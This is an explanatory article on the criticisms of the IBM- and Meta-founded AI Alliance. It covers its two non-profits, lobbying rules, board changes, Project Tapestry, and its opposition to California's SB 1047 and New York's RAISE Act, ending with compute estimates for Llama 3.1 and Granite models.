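# Criticisms of the AI Alliance as a corporate coalition

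## What the AI Alliance is and what it is accused of

The AI Alliance is a coalition of companies, universities, research institutes and non-profit groups that promotes the open development of artificial intelligence. IBM and Meta launched it on 5 December 2023. It began with more than 50 members and now has more than 200. Critics say it serves the commercial interests of its two founders, lobbies against rules for the most advanced AI models, and lacks several of the companies that build those models.

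### The launch

In its launch announcement the AI Alliance listed 57 organisations, IBM and Meta included. They ranged from chipmakers (AMD, Intel) and AI start-ups (Hugging Face, Stability AI) to universities such as Yale and Tokyo, the physics laboratory CERN, and two US government agencies, NASA and the National Science Foundation. The announcement called them "founding members and collaborators" without marking which were which. It set out six aims:

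- benchmarks, evaluation standards and a catalogue of vetted safety tools
- open foundation models, including multilingual and scientific ones
- software that helps more kinds of AI hardware into use
- training in AI skills, and support for academic research
- educational material for the public and for policymakers, including on "precision regulation"
- events and initiatives that encourage open development

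Working groups run by members would carry out the alliance's work, and the founders promised a governing board and a technical oversight committee, but none of this was settled at launch. Darío Gil, then head of IBM's research division, told Weiss (2023, *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*) that the details of governance were still open and might lead to an external non-profit.

Reporters took the launch as a move against competitors. Weiss called it an apparent attempt to challenge OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Gil complained of a year of conversation about "a very small number of institutions", and when Weiss asked which ones, he answered, "You know who." Axios' *Open source AI fights back* (2023) described the Alliance as attacking the makers of closed models. The founders gave broader reasons for the launch but made little effort to hide the rivalry.

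### What "open" means, and some other terms

The new AI Alliance promoted openness but had no definition of "open". Sriram Raghavan, an IBM vice president, said a working group would form a view, probably one with several levels of openness (Lazzaro, 2023, *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate*). The missing definition matters because people use the word to mean at least two different things.

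A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the software that runs them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer publishes the training data and code. As of July 2026, the largest open-weight model was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

Open source AI is a more demanding idea, under which anyone may use, study, modify and share the system. People disagree about how much a developer must release to use the name. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has long maintained the definition of open source software, published one for AI in 2024. That definition requires the code that prepares the data, trains the model and runs it, plus enough detail about the data for others to build something equivalent. Apertus, which a Swiss consortium released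 in September 2025, is a fully open model. Meta's Llama models are the standard disputed case. Meta calls them open source, but their licence forbids some uses and Meta does not disclose the training data. Critics call this open-washing, meaning calling a product open while withholding much of what the label normally covers. Lazzaro noted that Meta was now helping to lead the group that would redefine the levels.

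A frontier model is one of the most capable general models of its time, as GPT-4 was in 2023. A frontier model can be open-weight, as Kimi K3 is, or closed. Laws often identify frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports from developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Compute is a rough proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate it before testing the model's capabilities.

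Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Critics now use the phrase against the Alliance, but on the day the Alliance launched, Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, used it against rivals. He said they were "trying to raise fears about open-source innovation" (O'Brien, 2023, *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*), and compared this to Microsoft's decades of opposition to free programs that competed with Windows and Office. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made a similar accusation that autumn against OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Those three companies and Microsoft had already formed their own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

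### Why people disagree about releasing weights

The first argument for releasing model weights is access. A university or small company that cannot download a model has to rent it on the owner's terms. If it has the weights, it can run the model on its own machines, adapt it to a neglected language or a branch of medicine, and examine how it works. Outside scrutiny can also find faults that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. The second argument is competition. If good models are free to download, a handful of firms cannot set the price of the technology or decide what it will and won't output. LeCun put this last point in cultural terms, arguing that AI will come to hold most human knowledge and that everyone should be able to contribute to it. O'Brien reported that even Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that companies have commercial incentives against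 open source.

Critics object to releasing model weights for two reasons. First, developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the results of that training are stored in the same file of numbers as the rest of the model, so anyone who has the file can train the refusals out. Biden's order named this "removal of safeguards" as a security risk, while also crediting open weights with substantial benefits to innovation. Second, nobody can recall a release. A company that serves its model over the internet can watch for abuse, correct a fault overnight or close an account, but those options are gone once thousands of people have copies. David Evan Harris, a scholar at Berkeley, told O'Brien that even the models of 2023 could feed disinformation campaigns in elections. Sutskever was concerned about a later system that could set up its own biological laboratory.

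Much of the dispute is about how much a downloaded model adds to what a malicious person could already do, and the answer changes as models improve. Someone can consistently support the release of a modest model and oppose the release of a very powerful one. This is why the two camps came to clash over rules for frontier models rather than rules for AI in general.

### Two non-profits and what they may do

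Eighteen months later, on 20 June 2025, the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had incorporated the external non-profit Gil had mentioned as two separate bodies, with IBM and Meta as founding co-chairs of both. One does research and education and is a 501(c)(3), the US tax status for charities. The other handles advocacy, policy and industry standards and is a 501(c)(6), the status for trade associations. On its help page, the AI Alliance says that the trade association "promotes our common business interests", while the charity promotes charitable, educational and scientific purposes.

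The names have changed since then. In June 2025 the two were an "open AI research and education lab" and an "AI open technology and advocacy association". On its home page, the AI Alliance now calls them the AI Alliance Community and the AI Alliance Association. Elsewhere on its sites, it calls the Association the Open Source AI Association, the AI Alliance Industry Association or the AI Alliance Innovation Association. The Association's title no longer includes the word "advocacy", but the description of its work still does.

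The choice of legal form matters mostly for lobbying. A charity may lobby, but only within limits, which Chung (2025), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, set out for the US Congress. By default, lobbying may be "no substantial part" of its activities. No fixed percentage defines "substantial": the IRS, the US tax authority, weighs the time and money involved, and courts have let charities spend between 5% and 20% of their budgets this way. A charity can instead choose a numerical test. It may then spend on lobbying, free of tax, 20% of its first $500,000 of expenditure, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next and 5% of everything above that, up to a ceiling of $1 million. For a charity that spends $2 million a year, the sum is

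$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $25,000 = $250,000.

A charity may spend only a quarter of the allowance on appeals to the general public. It pays a 25% tax on any excess, and it loses its tax exemption if it regularly exceeds the limit by more than half.

"Lobbying" is also narrower in tax law than in ordinary speech. It covers attempts to influence legislation, whether by approaching legislators or by urging the public to do so. According to Chung, it generally excludes non-partisan research, discussion of broad issues not tied to specific legislation, testimony that a legislature has requested, and contact with government agencies on matters other than legislation. The Community could therefore publish a study of the benefits of open models, or send an agency its views on a proposed rule, without using any of its allowance.

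As a 501(c)(6), the Association has no such ceiling on lobbying, so long as the lobbying furthers its exempt purpose. Chung notes that lobbying may be a business association's only activity. The Association may also take part in election campaigns as a secondary activity, which a charity may never do. The main condition is the IRS requirement that a business league improve conditions for a whole line of business rather than perform services for individual members. A trade association is expected to pursue commercial interests, so the damaging finding would be that the Association puts two members' interests ahead of the rest.

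The pairing is not unusual. In 1983 the Supreme Court pointed out in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* that a group that wants to lobby heavily can put its other work into a separate charity. But the AI Alliance's two halves are closely linked. According to its *Leadership* page, one programme team runs the marketing and finances of both, and every member of the Association automatically belongs to the Community. The AI Alliance's "About" page also lists advocacy among the charity's purposes. This is all legal, but it makes it hard for outsiders to treat the Community as a research body with no stake in the Association's politics.

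Membership fees fund the Association. Joining the Community is free, though its members are expected to contribute time, staff or other resources to at least one project. According to the AI Alliance's help page, the Association's annual dues are $1,250 for a company with fewer than 100 employees, $15,000 for one with up to 999 and $50,000 for a larger one. An "anchor member" pays $75,000, so two of them pay more than 100 companies in the lowest tier combined. Anchor members join by invitation only and get a seat on the programme steering committee.

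The AI Alliance's membership page for the Association lists a different set of tiers, without prices, and the higher ones give members influence over policy. A Platinum member gets a seat on the policy steering committee, and a Gold member gets a vote for it. The dues fund a publicity campaign, explanatory papers, briefings for Congress and federal agencies, and a proposed policy framework for AI, all running through 2026 and 2027. The page warns members that they cannot deduct the share of their dues that goes to lobbying. It says the effort is needed because the other side "is well-organized and well-funded" and regulation might block open source models.

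Trade associations and charities must both make public an annual tax return that includes information about their political activity. But the public version does not name large donors to a trade association, or to a charity that draws on broad public support.

### Three separate charges

Not many critics have aimed at the Alliance by name. One who did, in Scientific American's *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call*, brought up Meta's lay-offs and IBM's hiring freeze, and then allowed that the two companies "might have a point" in keeping their distance from their rivals' secrecy. Other complaints concern Meta alone, or IBM alone, or open models in general, and they count against the Alliance only with some further argument. Sorted by what a critic would have to prove, the accusations come to three:

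1. The Alliance exists to advance the commercial interests of IBM and Meta, which control it.
2. The Alliance is a lobbying bloc that works to defeat or weaken rules for frontier models.
3. The Alliance claims to speak for an open AI community, but its membership is lopsided, above all because OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic are absent.

The charge about IBM and Meta concerns motive and control, and the evidence for it is board seats, money and business strategy. For the lobbying charge, the evidence is letters, bills and meetings. The membership charge is about representation, and a critic would start from the list of members and what the Alliance says on their behalf.

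Each of the three criticisms could be true without the others, though people tend to treat them as one. If IBM and Meta used the Alliance only to draw developers towards their own tools, never wrote to a legislator, and had every major laboratory as a member, only the charge of self-interest would be true. If universities ran the Alliance, Google and OpenAI belonged to it, and most members sincerely believed that limits on frontier models would harm science, it might still lobby against every bill that proposed them. The lobbying charge would then be true, even though the founders weren't in control and no major laboratory was missing. A scholarly club that earned its founders nothing and stayed out of politics could still have a lopsided membership, because the companies with closed models saw no reason to join.

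## The charge that it serves IBM and Meta

The charge is true only if IBM and Meta profit from open models, they control the Alliance, and its work favours them over the public. The first condition is easy to show, but the other two are harder. Since 2023, the answers for IBM and for Meta have also grown more different.

### How free models make money

Neither founder depends on selling access to a model. IBM earns its money mainly from software and consulting, and Meta from advertising.

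The model is only one part of what IBM's clients buy. Suppose a bank with $10 million for an AI system expects to pay $4 million to a company like OpenAI to use its model, and $6 million to IBM to connect that model to the bank's records and keep it secure. If a free model does the job nearly as well, the bank saves much of the $4 million (it still needs computers to run the model on), and IBM can compete for the savings. Economists call the model and IBM's services complements, meaning that when one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, expects something like this. According to SiliconANGLE's *Arvind Krishna AMA at IBM Think 2026* (2026), he thinks that models must become interchangeable and that value is moving to the platform layer, the software that governs and connects them.

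Before the AI Alliance, IBM invested a billion dollars in an open-source operating system. In the AI Now Institute's *The deceptive fantasy behind Llama 2 and other open source AI*, the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, cited that investment as an early example of big business backing free software. The AI Conference's speaker biography, *Anthony Annunziata*, credits the IBM executive with both basing the company's product strategy on open technologies and leading the creation of the Alliance.

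Meta's reasons are different, and Mark Zuckerberg gave them in a public letter in July 2024. As the rebuttal *Contra Zuckerberg on ‘Open Source AI’* summarises it, Meta gains from what outsiders build on its models, Zuckerberg saw no way to keep a lasting lead in models, and access to AI isn't core to Meta's business. The licence also gives Meta some protection. According to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), Llama 2 and 3 are free only for companies with under 700 million users, and nobody may train another language model on their outputs. The user limit doesn't affect a hospital or a start-up, but it stops the few companies of Meta's size from using the models for free.

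Free models also hurt the companies that sell access, and some analysts thought the Alliance was meant to do this. Pierre Ferragu's team at New Street Research called the launch "an alliance against leaders", according to Fierce Network's *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance poised to square up*. The team thought the members were worried about the dominance of Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft and perhaps Google, and wanted common standards to keep those companies from building closed systems too strong to escape. Ritu Jyoti of the research firm IDC added that the Alliance would give customers alternatives to the public cloud, such as running AI on their own premises. IBM sells such on-premises systems. New Street also warned that similar coalitions, like the Open RAN group in telecoms, had failed to benefit the companies leading them.

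By May 2026, however, IBM was calling itself an integrator and promoting partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so its interest is not simply in seeing its rivals fail. It can accept closed models as long as clients can switch between them.

IBM and Meta profit from open models, but that alone is a weak complaint. A university that downloads a free model also benefits, whatever the company's reasons for releasing it.

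### Who runs the Alliance

When the AI Alliance announced its two non-profits in June 2025, it planned for Annunziata and an unnamed person from Meta to co-chair both boards. That gave IBM and Meta two of the six seats at the Community, the research and education body, and two of the four at the Association, the trade body that lobbies. With one vote per director, they could have blocked any proposal at the Association, but couldn't have passed one without another director's vote.

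The boards have changed a lot since then:

| Date | Community board | Association board |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | IBM, Meta (unnamed), BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons, ETH Zurich (unnamed) | IBM, Meta (unnamed), Aitomatic, ServiceNow |
| April 2026 | The same, with Meta and ETH Zurich "to be announced" | The same, with Meta "to be announced" |
| June 2026 | IBM, Aitomatic, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons | IBM, Aitomatic, BrightQuery |
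| August 2026 | IBM (chair), AMI Labs, Aitomatic, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons | IBM |
| November 2026 | AMI Labs, Aitomatic, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons | No names listed |

Meta seems never to have filled its seats. The AI Alliance still listed no names for them in April 2026, and by June it had dropped them from its list. The AMI Labs seat belongs to Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, but it would be a mistake to count it as Meta's, because LeCun now has his own start-up. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that he left Meta to build "world models", systems meant to learn how the world works, and that he thinks large language models are a dead end.

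IBM kept its leadership role for longer. In August 2026 Annunziata chaired the Community and was the only person the AI Alliance listed for the Association. By late November the AI Alliance had removed Annunziata from both lists, apparently without announcing a departure, and it now lists nobody for the Association. A corporation needs directors, so presumably somebody sits on that board, but outsiders can't tell who directs the half of the Alliance that lobbies, which is odd for a group that campaigns for openness.

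IBM also has more influence than its board seats suggest, because it supplies some of the people who do the work. On the seven-person team that the two bodies share, the head for Europe, Agata Ferretti, who deals with EU policymakers and standards bodies, is based at IBM Research in Zurich. The team's head of technology, Dean Wampler, gave his affiliation as "The AI Alliance and IBM" in a June 2026 talk (Wampler (2026), in *Consortium Training*). IBM's New York offices hosted the gathering described in AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline*, and another meetup in October. This support isn't sinister, since projects need staff and rooms, and the analyst Patrick Moorhead had said at the launch that the Alliance would succeed only if members put in real resources, as IBM was doing. But an organisation that relies on IBM for its heads of technology and Europe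 would find it hard to take a position that IBM disliked.

The money is harder to trace. IBM and Meta were still listed as members on the Association's page in July 2026, but the AI Alliance does not say there what either company pays. The two bodies share a campaign target of more than $100 million for open data, models and agents. Raising that from one year's dues would take more than 1,300 members paying $75,000 each, the top published rate, so most of the money would have to come from elsewhere. In a July webinar, the AI Alliance presented the Association as a way to raise funds for research projects as well as policy work. The Community can seek donations itself, but its charitable status is unsettled. It was described in the 2025 announcement as a registered 501(c)(3), but according to a November 2026 notice on AI Alliance's *Blogs*, its application for recognition was still pending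 with the IRS.

In mid-2025, a critic could fairly say that the two founders, IBM and Meta, were in charge. By the end of 2026, that no longer described Meta well. It was still partly true of IBM, though more through its staff than its votes. Nobody outside the Association can check it.

### Llama and the missing definition

Soon after the launch, Wai Chee Dimock, a scholar at Harvard's Center for the Environment, criticized the founders in Scientific American. Dimock called the Alliance's goals critically important and its membership impressive, but asked whether IBM and Meta were open about their own practices. Kenyan content moderators had sued over their treatment by Meta, and the company had cut more than 21,000 jobs between November 2022 and May 2023. Within a day of the Alliance's launch, Meta announced an image generator trained on 1.1 billion Facebook and Instagram photos. Dimock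 worried that "openness" might mean exploiting users' privacy and property. Dimock also mentioned a provisional clause in the EU's AI Act that exempted certain open-source models from the strict rules for commercial products.

Most of this is evidence about the two companies rather than the Alliance, which didn't employ the moderators or build the image generator. The EU clause matters more, because companies have a financial reason to want a loose definition of "open source" if the label can exempt their models from regulation. Dimock did not oppose open models. The essay suggested that Llama, which outsiders could inspect, might turn out to be less unsafe than OpenAI's products, and it called for broad public understanding of AI and a counterweight to corporate dominance.

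In Fortune on the day of the launch, Lazzaro quoted researchers who had called Meta's claim that Llama 2 was open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". They were probably Widder, Whittaker and West, whose 2023 paper *Open (For Business)* found that people use "open" and "open source" for AI in confusing ways, often as aspiration or marketing. The Open Source Initiative, whose rules forbid licences from discriminating against persons, groups or fields of endeavour, accused Meta in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". One such condition is Llama's 700-million-user limit.

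*Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites an argument by Liesenfeld and Dingemanse that firms use the open-source label to win reputation and users without following the norms that earned open source its good name. Lazzaro suspected that Meta had a more ambitious goal, to use the Alliance to change the ideals of open source instead of meeting them.

The graded scale that IBM's Sriram Raghavan suggested to Lazzaro has some merit, perhaps with a minimum that every developer must release. A good scale would give users more information than a yes or a no. It could also give a respectable grade to a model that fails the ordinary test.

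The Alliance does not appear to have adopted a definition since. Its *Defining Open Source AI* argued against a single "monolithic definition" on the grounds that it might discourage developers from opening their best models. The Alliance was especially worried about regulators writing a narrow definition into law, which it thought could leave the most advanced technology with a few large companies.

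This is the best evidence that the Alliance's work favours a founder. If lawmakers used the strict definition, Llama would lose any exemption that came with the name, so Meta stands to gain from the Alliance's position. But many smaller developers also publish weights without everything else, and they would lose the exemption too. There is no public evidence that Meta dictated the position, and it may just be what most developers of open-weight models want.

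Lazzaro also gave the standard defence, that members such as CERN, the National Science Foundation and more than a dozen academic institutions provide "some sense of balance". Members can start and run projects without the founders' permission, and in 2025 a steering committee from 20 organisations, including universities and government, oversaw the programme. This gives members real influence over research, but it is less clear that they influence what the Alliance says in public. ETH Zurich's place on the Community's board disappeared at about the same time as Meta's, and no other university or public body has taken it, although LeCun is also a professor at New York University. The Linux Foundation, which Lazzaro also named as a counterweight, later published a study of the benefits of open source AI that was sponsored by Meta. The study brought new accusations of open-washing against Meta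 (ITPro's *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper*).

### Project Tapestry

The Alliance's best answer to the charge is probably Project Tapestry, which it launched in April 2026 with LeCun as chief science advisor. The project is meant to let institutions in many countries train one large model together without handing over their data. Each participant trains a copy of a shared base model on its own data and machines, then sends back only the changes to the weights. A central team reviews the changes, merges them into a new base model and sends that out, and the cycle repeats. Any participant can also adapt the base model to its own language or industry and keep full control of the result.

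The first results came in September. Four sites, including the Indian project BharatGen and Monash University in Australia, trained shared models while their data stayed where it was. Some of what they learned was discouraging, as AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* sets out:

- With the total amount of training unchanged, halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse.
- The Indian site had more computing power than the Australian one, finished its data first and took in only a couple of its partner's updates.
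- Further training on culturally specific material changed a model's answers to surveys about values, but didn't significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use.

A publicity exercise for two companies would probably have left these out. But the project is still at an early stage. The Alliance planned a small model trained from scratch for the end of 2026, and an attempt at a frontier model no earlier than summer 2027, if it can find the money and computers. So far the public has received some research findings and open code.

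The consortium that the Alliance names includes Aitomatic and Common Crawl, but not IBM or Meta. Aitomatic and Common Crawl both have executives on the Community's board, and Aitomatic's chief executive, Christopher Nguyen, is also Tapestry's chief architect. If the project does favour a particular company, it is more likely to be Aitomatic than Meta. Aitomatic has also led other Alliance work, including SemiKong, an open model for the semiconductor industry.

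IBM's role is larger than the list of partners suggests. According to AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, Ferretti organised the sessions at the planning workshop in Paris in May 2026, Wampler presented as co-lead on the architecture, and Annunziata closed both days. Nobody from Meta was on the list of attendees. Tapestry's theme is "sovereign AI", which a country or institution can control for itself. IBM sells sovereign AI, and in July 2026 it announced a deal with the Indian company Sarvam around IBM's own product, Sovereign Core (IBM, 2026).

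The overlap is closest at BharatGen, which the AI Alliance announced in June 2026 as Tapestry's anchor in India. IBM (2025) had already announced a partnership in which BharatGen would build demonstrations on IBM's watsonx and Red Hat products. In February 2026, IBM (2026) said it would work with BharatGen and NxtGen to advise the state of Andhra Pradesh on a sovereign AI system. In November, the Alliance's blog promoted the three organisations' design for such systems.

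The Alliance is lending a non-profit's reputation to an idea that IBM expects to make money from, and it would be more convincing if it said so. But calling it a sales channel for IBM goes too far, since IBM's competitors can also use Tapestry's code and findings, and staff from AMD and Nvidia took part in the Paris workshop.

### Meta's closed models

Meta's conduct in 2026 is hard to interpret. The company kept its Muse models closed, which is strange for the co-founder of a coalition for open AI. Then in August Zuckerberg announced that Meta would open Muse Spark 1.2, one of its most powerful models, and release several open models called Muse Glimmer. He presented this as a challenge to Chinese developers, and Meta's shares rose almost 2% before the market opened, according to International Business Times' *Meta Shares Rise After Open Sourcing a Powerful AI* (2026).

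Meta's closed models are good evidence that its support for openness depended on its commercial interests. Zuckerberg's 2024 case for openness rested partly on what suited the company, and Meta could change course when something else suited it better. Its return to openness looks commercial too. This makes it less likely that Meta supported the Alliance on principle.

They are poor evidence that the Alliance works for Meta, because the Alliance didn't follow Meta. It launched Tapestry while Meta's board seats were empty. The project is based on a criticism of how companies like Meta release models, deciding everything in private and then publishing the weights. "Most of the world downloads the result," LeCun wrote. "Almost no one shapes the process." At the Paris workshop, Nguyen said that partners must not lose what they rely on "because somebody changed their business model or their strategy".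 Nguyen named no company, but the description fits Meta well enough. However, the Alliance kept Meta's name on its membership page and doesn't seem to have criticised the company openly.

Meta may no longer need much from the Alliance's research, but it can still use the political work. In the essay that announced the August releases, Zuckerberg asked Washington to remove hurdles for American open-source models, especially restrictions on training data. The Association's members are paying for a campaign against rules that could block open models, and Meta stands to gain if the campaign succeeds, whether or not it ever fills a board seat.

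## The charge that it is a lobbying bloc against frontier-model rules

People who call the Alliance a lobbying bloc could mean that it lobbies, that it opposes any binding rules for frontier models, or that it opposes them on behalf of its founders, IBM and Meta. The Alliance openly says it lobbies. Its record is fairly good evidence that it opposes frontier rules in general, but the evidence that it does so for its founders is mixed.

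### The lobbying

In February 2024, two months after its launch, the AI Alliance set up its first two working groups, one on safety tools and one on policy advocacy. It gave the policy group the job of publishing members' opinions on regulation and speaking to policymakers on behalf of everyone who relies on open source AI. The group met every two weeks. According to the Alliance's *AI Policy Advocacy Working Group*, it published comments for two US agencies and a statement against a California bill, and was working on submissions for Japan's competition authority, the Australian government and the Paris AI summit.

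The Association took over this role in 2025, without the limits on lobbying that bind a charity. The AI Alliance says on its membership page that it created the Association to "independently and assertively advocate" for open source AI. The Association plans to write a modern version of the "Framework for Global Electronic Commerce", the Clinton administration's 1997 internet policy, which urged governments to let the private sector lead and to avoid undue restrictions. This choice of model suggests that the Association wants little regulation.

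No lobbying registration in the Alliance's name has surfaced, nor has any formal policy submission from 2026. Federal and state lobbying registers and the Association's tax returns would show how much it lobbies.

IBM and Meta can reach legislators without the Alliance. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted 55 lobbyists working on AI for Meta in 2025, and IBM is a client of a well-known Washington lobbyist, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. The Alliance's main value to them is probably its breadth. A legislator who might discount a letter from Meta will find it harder to discount one from a group with more than 200 members, many of them universities.

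### SB 1047 and the RAISE Act

The Alliance has publicly fought two state bills on frontier models. The first was California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces a late version of the bill, which covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The bill required developers to publish a written safety protocol and be able to shut a model down before they trained it. Before releasing the model, they had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage or mass casualties from a biological weapon. They could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would check compliance every year.

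The Alliance came out against the bill in May 2024. It seems to have relied on public statements at first. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) lists 21 organisations that had registered objections by June. The Alliance, IBM and Meta are not among them. In September the Alliance asked for a veto in a very short statement. It wrote that the bill would burden open-source development, limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make people more dependent on proprietary systems, but cited no particular clause. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it at the end of that month.

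The Alliance made a fuller case the next year against New York's RAISE Act, which also combined a compute threshold with a written safety protocol. It sent a letter to the leaders of the state legislature on 10 June 2025 in the name of the Association, ten days before it announced the Association. The legislature passed the bill anyway that month, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, a lighter California law.

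The letter contains the Alliance's main objections to this kind of law, and most of them apply to SB 1047 as well.

**Misuse by other people.** The AI Alliance (2025) argued that the developer of an open model cannot foresee or prevent what other people do with it, so the developer should not be held responsible for them. This is its best argument, and the strongest evidence for it comes from a committee that favoured SB 1047. Under that bill, the original developer stayed responsible for an altered copy until someone had given it at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations of further training, which made it a new model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across such a range of changes. OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000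 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. GPT-4 had reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, so a user could start to change a model with about one 65-millionth of the text used to train it originally. The committee's answer was to let a state agency revise the threshold from 2027.

But the bill required less than the objection suggests. It required developers to take "reasonable care" and covered only very large harms. It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, and harms that the developer's model had not helped to cause. Developers also decide whether to release a model. If testers find that a model with its refusals trained out can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the developer's inability to supervise users is a reason not to publish the weights.

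Another complaint about open models mostly did not apply to the late version of the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, feared that nobody would build on a model that its developer had to be able to switch off (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The late version required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, so a hospital that had downloaded the model would have kept its copy.

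**Vague duties.** The Alliance told New York's legislators that their bill rested on "untested concepts", such as whether a developer could reasonably foresee a harmful use. Courts have used reasonable foreseeability in negligence cases for about a century, though they have had little chance to apply it to AI models. The complaint was fairer against early drafts of SB 1047, which required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe and defined this only as not meaning full or practical certainty. Legislators later changed the standard to "reasonable care", which is familiar from negligence law. They also dropped a proposed new regulator and replaced the criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one, according to *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024). The Alliance's September statement mentions none of these changes and merely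 repeats that its concerns from May "remain", which makes it harder to believe that its main objection was to the drafting.

In the New York letter, the Alliance called the compute threshold arbitrary and obsolete because small, efficient models were competing with the largest ones. It has a point. The California committee had also warned that a model below the threshold might be dangerous and one above it harmless, and Newsom complained in his veto message that SB 1047 looked only at the largest models. But if small models can be dangerous, the threshold exempts too many, which is a reason to cover more models or find a better test. The Alliance instead used the argument to call for dropping the New York bill.

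The Alliance predicted that the RAISE Act would be a "de facto ban" on large open models in New York, and that developers would forbid New York companies to use their models. A law like SB 1047 bans only models that pose an unreasonable risk, but open models would fail that test more often. Under SB 1047, developers had to consider what could happen after someone removed a model's safeguards, which is much easier once the weights are public. A developer might therefore be allowed to sell access to a model but not to release its weights.

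The Alliance is right that this falls harder on open developers, but people who worry about open release would reply that the danger is greater too. When the Alliance launched, the Berkeley scholar David Evan Harris compared AI to the science in the film *Oppenheimer*, saying people should think twice about sharing it. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology told O'Brien that it was "completely irresponsible" to release these models while there were no guardrails. Both were criticising open release, not the Alliance itself. But Carlton objected to open release without guardrails, and that objection is hard for the Alliance to answer while it promotes open release and fights the bills that would supply some guardrails.

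### Rules the Alliance would accept

The Alliance says it supports "thoughtful AI regulation". Its proposals are mostly for research, monitoring and public money. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, in 2024 the Alliance told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency studying open weights, that regulation should follow independent research into their marginal risk, or how much danger they add. When the agency advised the government to monitor open weights but not restrict them for the time being, the Alliance welcomed the advice.

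In March 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) sent the White House a longer list. It asked for:

- no export controls on open models
- no preference for proprietary models when agencies buy AI
- a permanent national computing resource for researchers
- "risk-based, interoperable frameworks" for AI internationally
- enough expertise inside government to work with industry on national-security risks

These are reasonable requests, and some would help with safety, but none would bind the developer of a frontier model.

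Marginal risk is a sensible test, and SB 1047 partly used it by excluding harms from information available elsewhere. An earlier draft counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The committee narrowed this test because, it said, the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree might escape the law by pointing out that anyone can pick up a knife. The Alliance could have offered to support the bill if the broader test were restored, but it doesn't seem to have done so publicly. Waiting for research is also risky. The committee quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which warned that if governments wait for concrete harms, regulation will almost certainly come too late.

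SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, was a better opportunity because it dropped the audits and the ban on risky releases. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, protects whistleblowers and caps fines at $1 million. It doesn't make developers guarantee how others will use a model, so the Alliance's best objection hardly applies. Anthropic supported the bill, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed it. The committee's summary doesn't mention the Alliance on either side, and if the Alliance took a position, it did so quietly. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

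The New York letter suggests why the Alliance didn't rush to support SB 53. Three months earlier, the Alliance had dismissed the RAISE Act's transparency requirements as "busy work" that would distract developers from the safety work they were already doing. So it objected to mandatory disclosure as well as liability. That objection looks a little weaker in hindsight, because Meta returned to open models in August 2026, months after SB 53 took effect. Disclosure rules evidently don't drive every large developer away from open release.

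The Alliance opposed both bills, kept opposing SB 1047 after major concessions, and has not publicly backed any binding rule on frontier models. For now, critics can fairly say that it opposes such rules in practice, though two bills are a small sample and it could still support a third.

### Which founder had more to lose

SB 1047 would have affected Meta and IBM very differently. A common estimate of the compute used to train a language model is

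training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is there because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training process corrects it. Meta's largest open model at the time was Llama 3.1 405B. IBM's Granite 3.0 8B came out the month after the veto. With the sizes that the two companies published, the estimates are:

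| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Share of SB 1047's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 38% |
| Granite 3.0 8B | 8 billion | 12 trillion | 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.6% |

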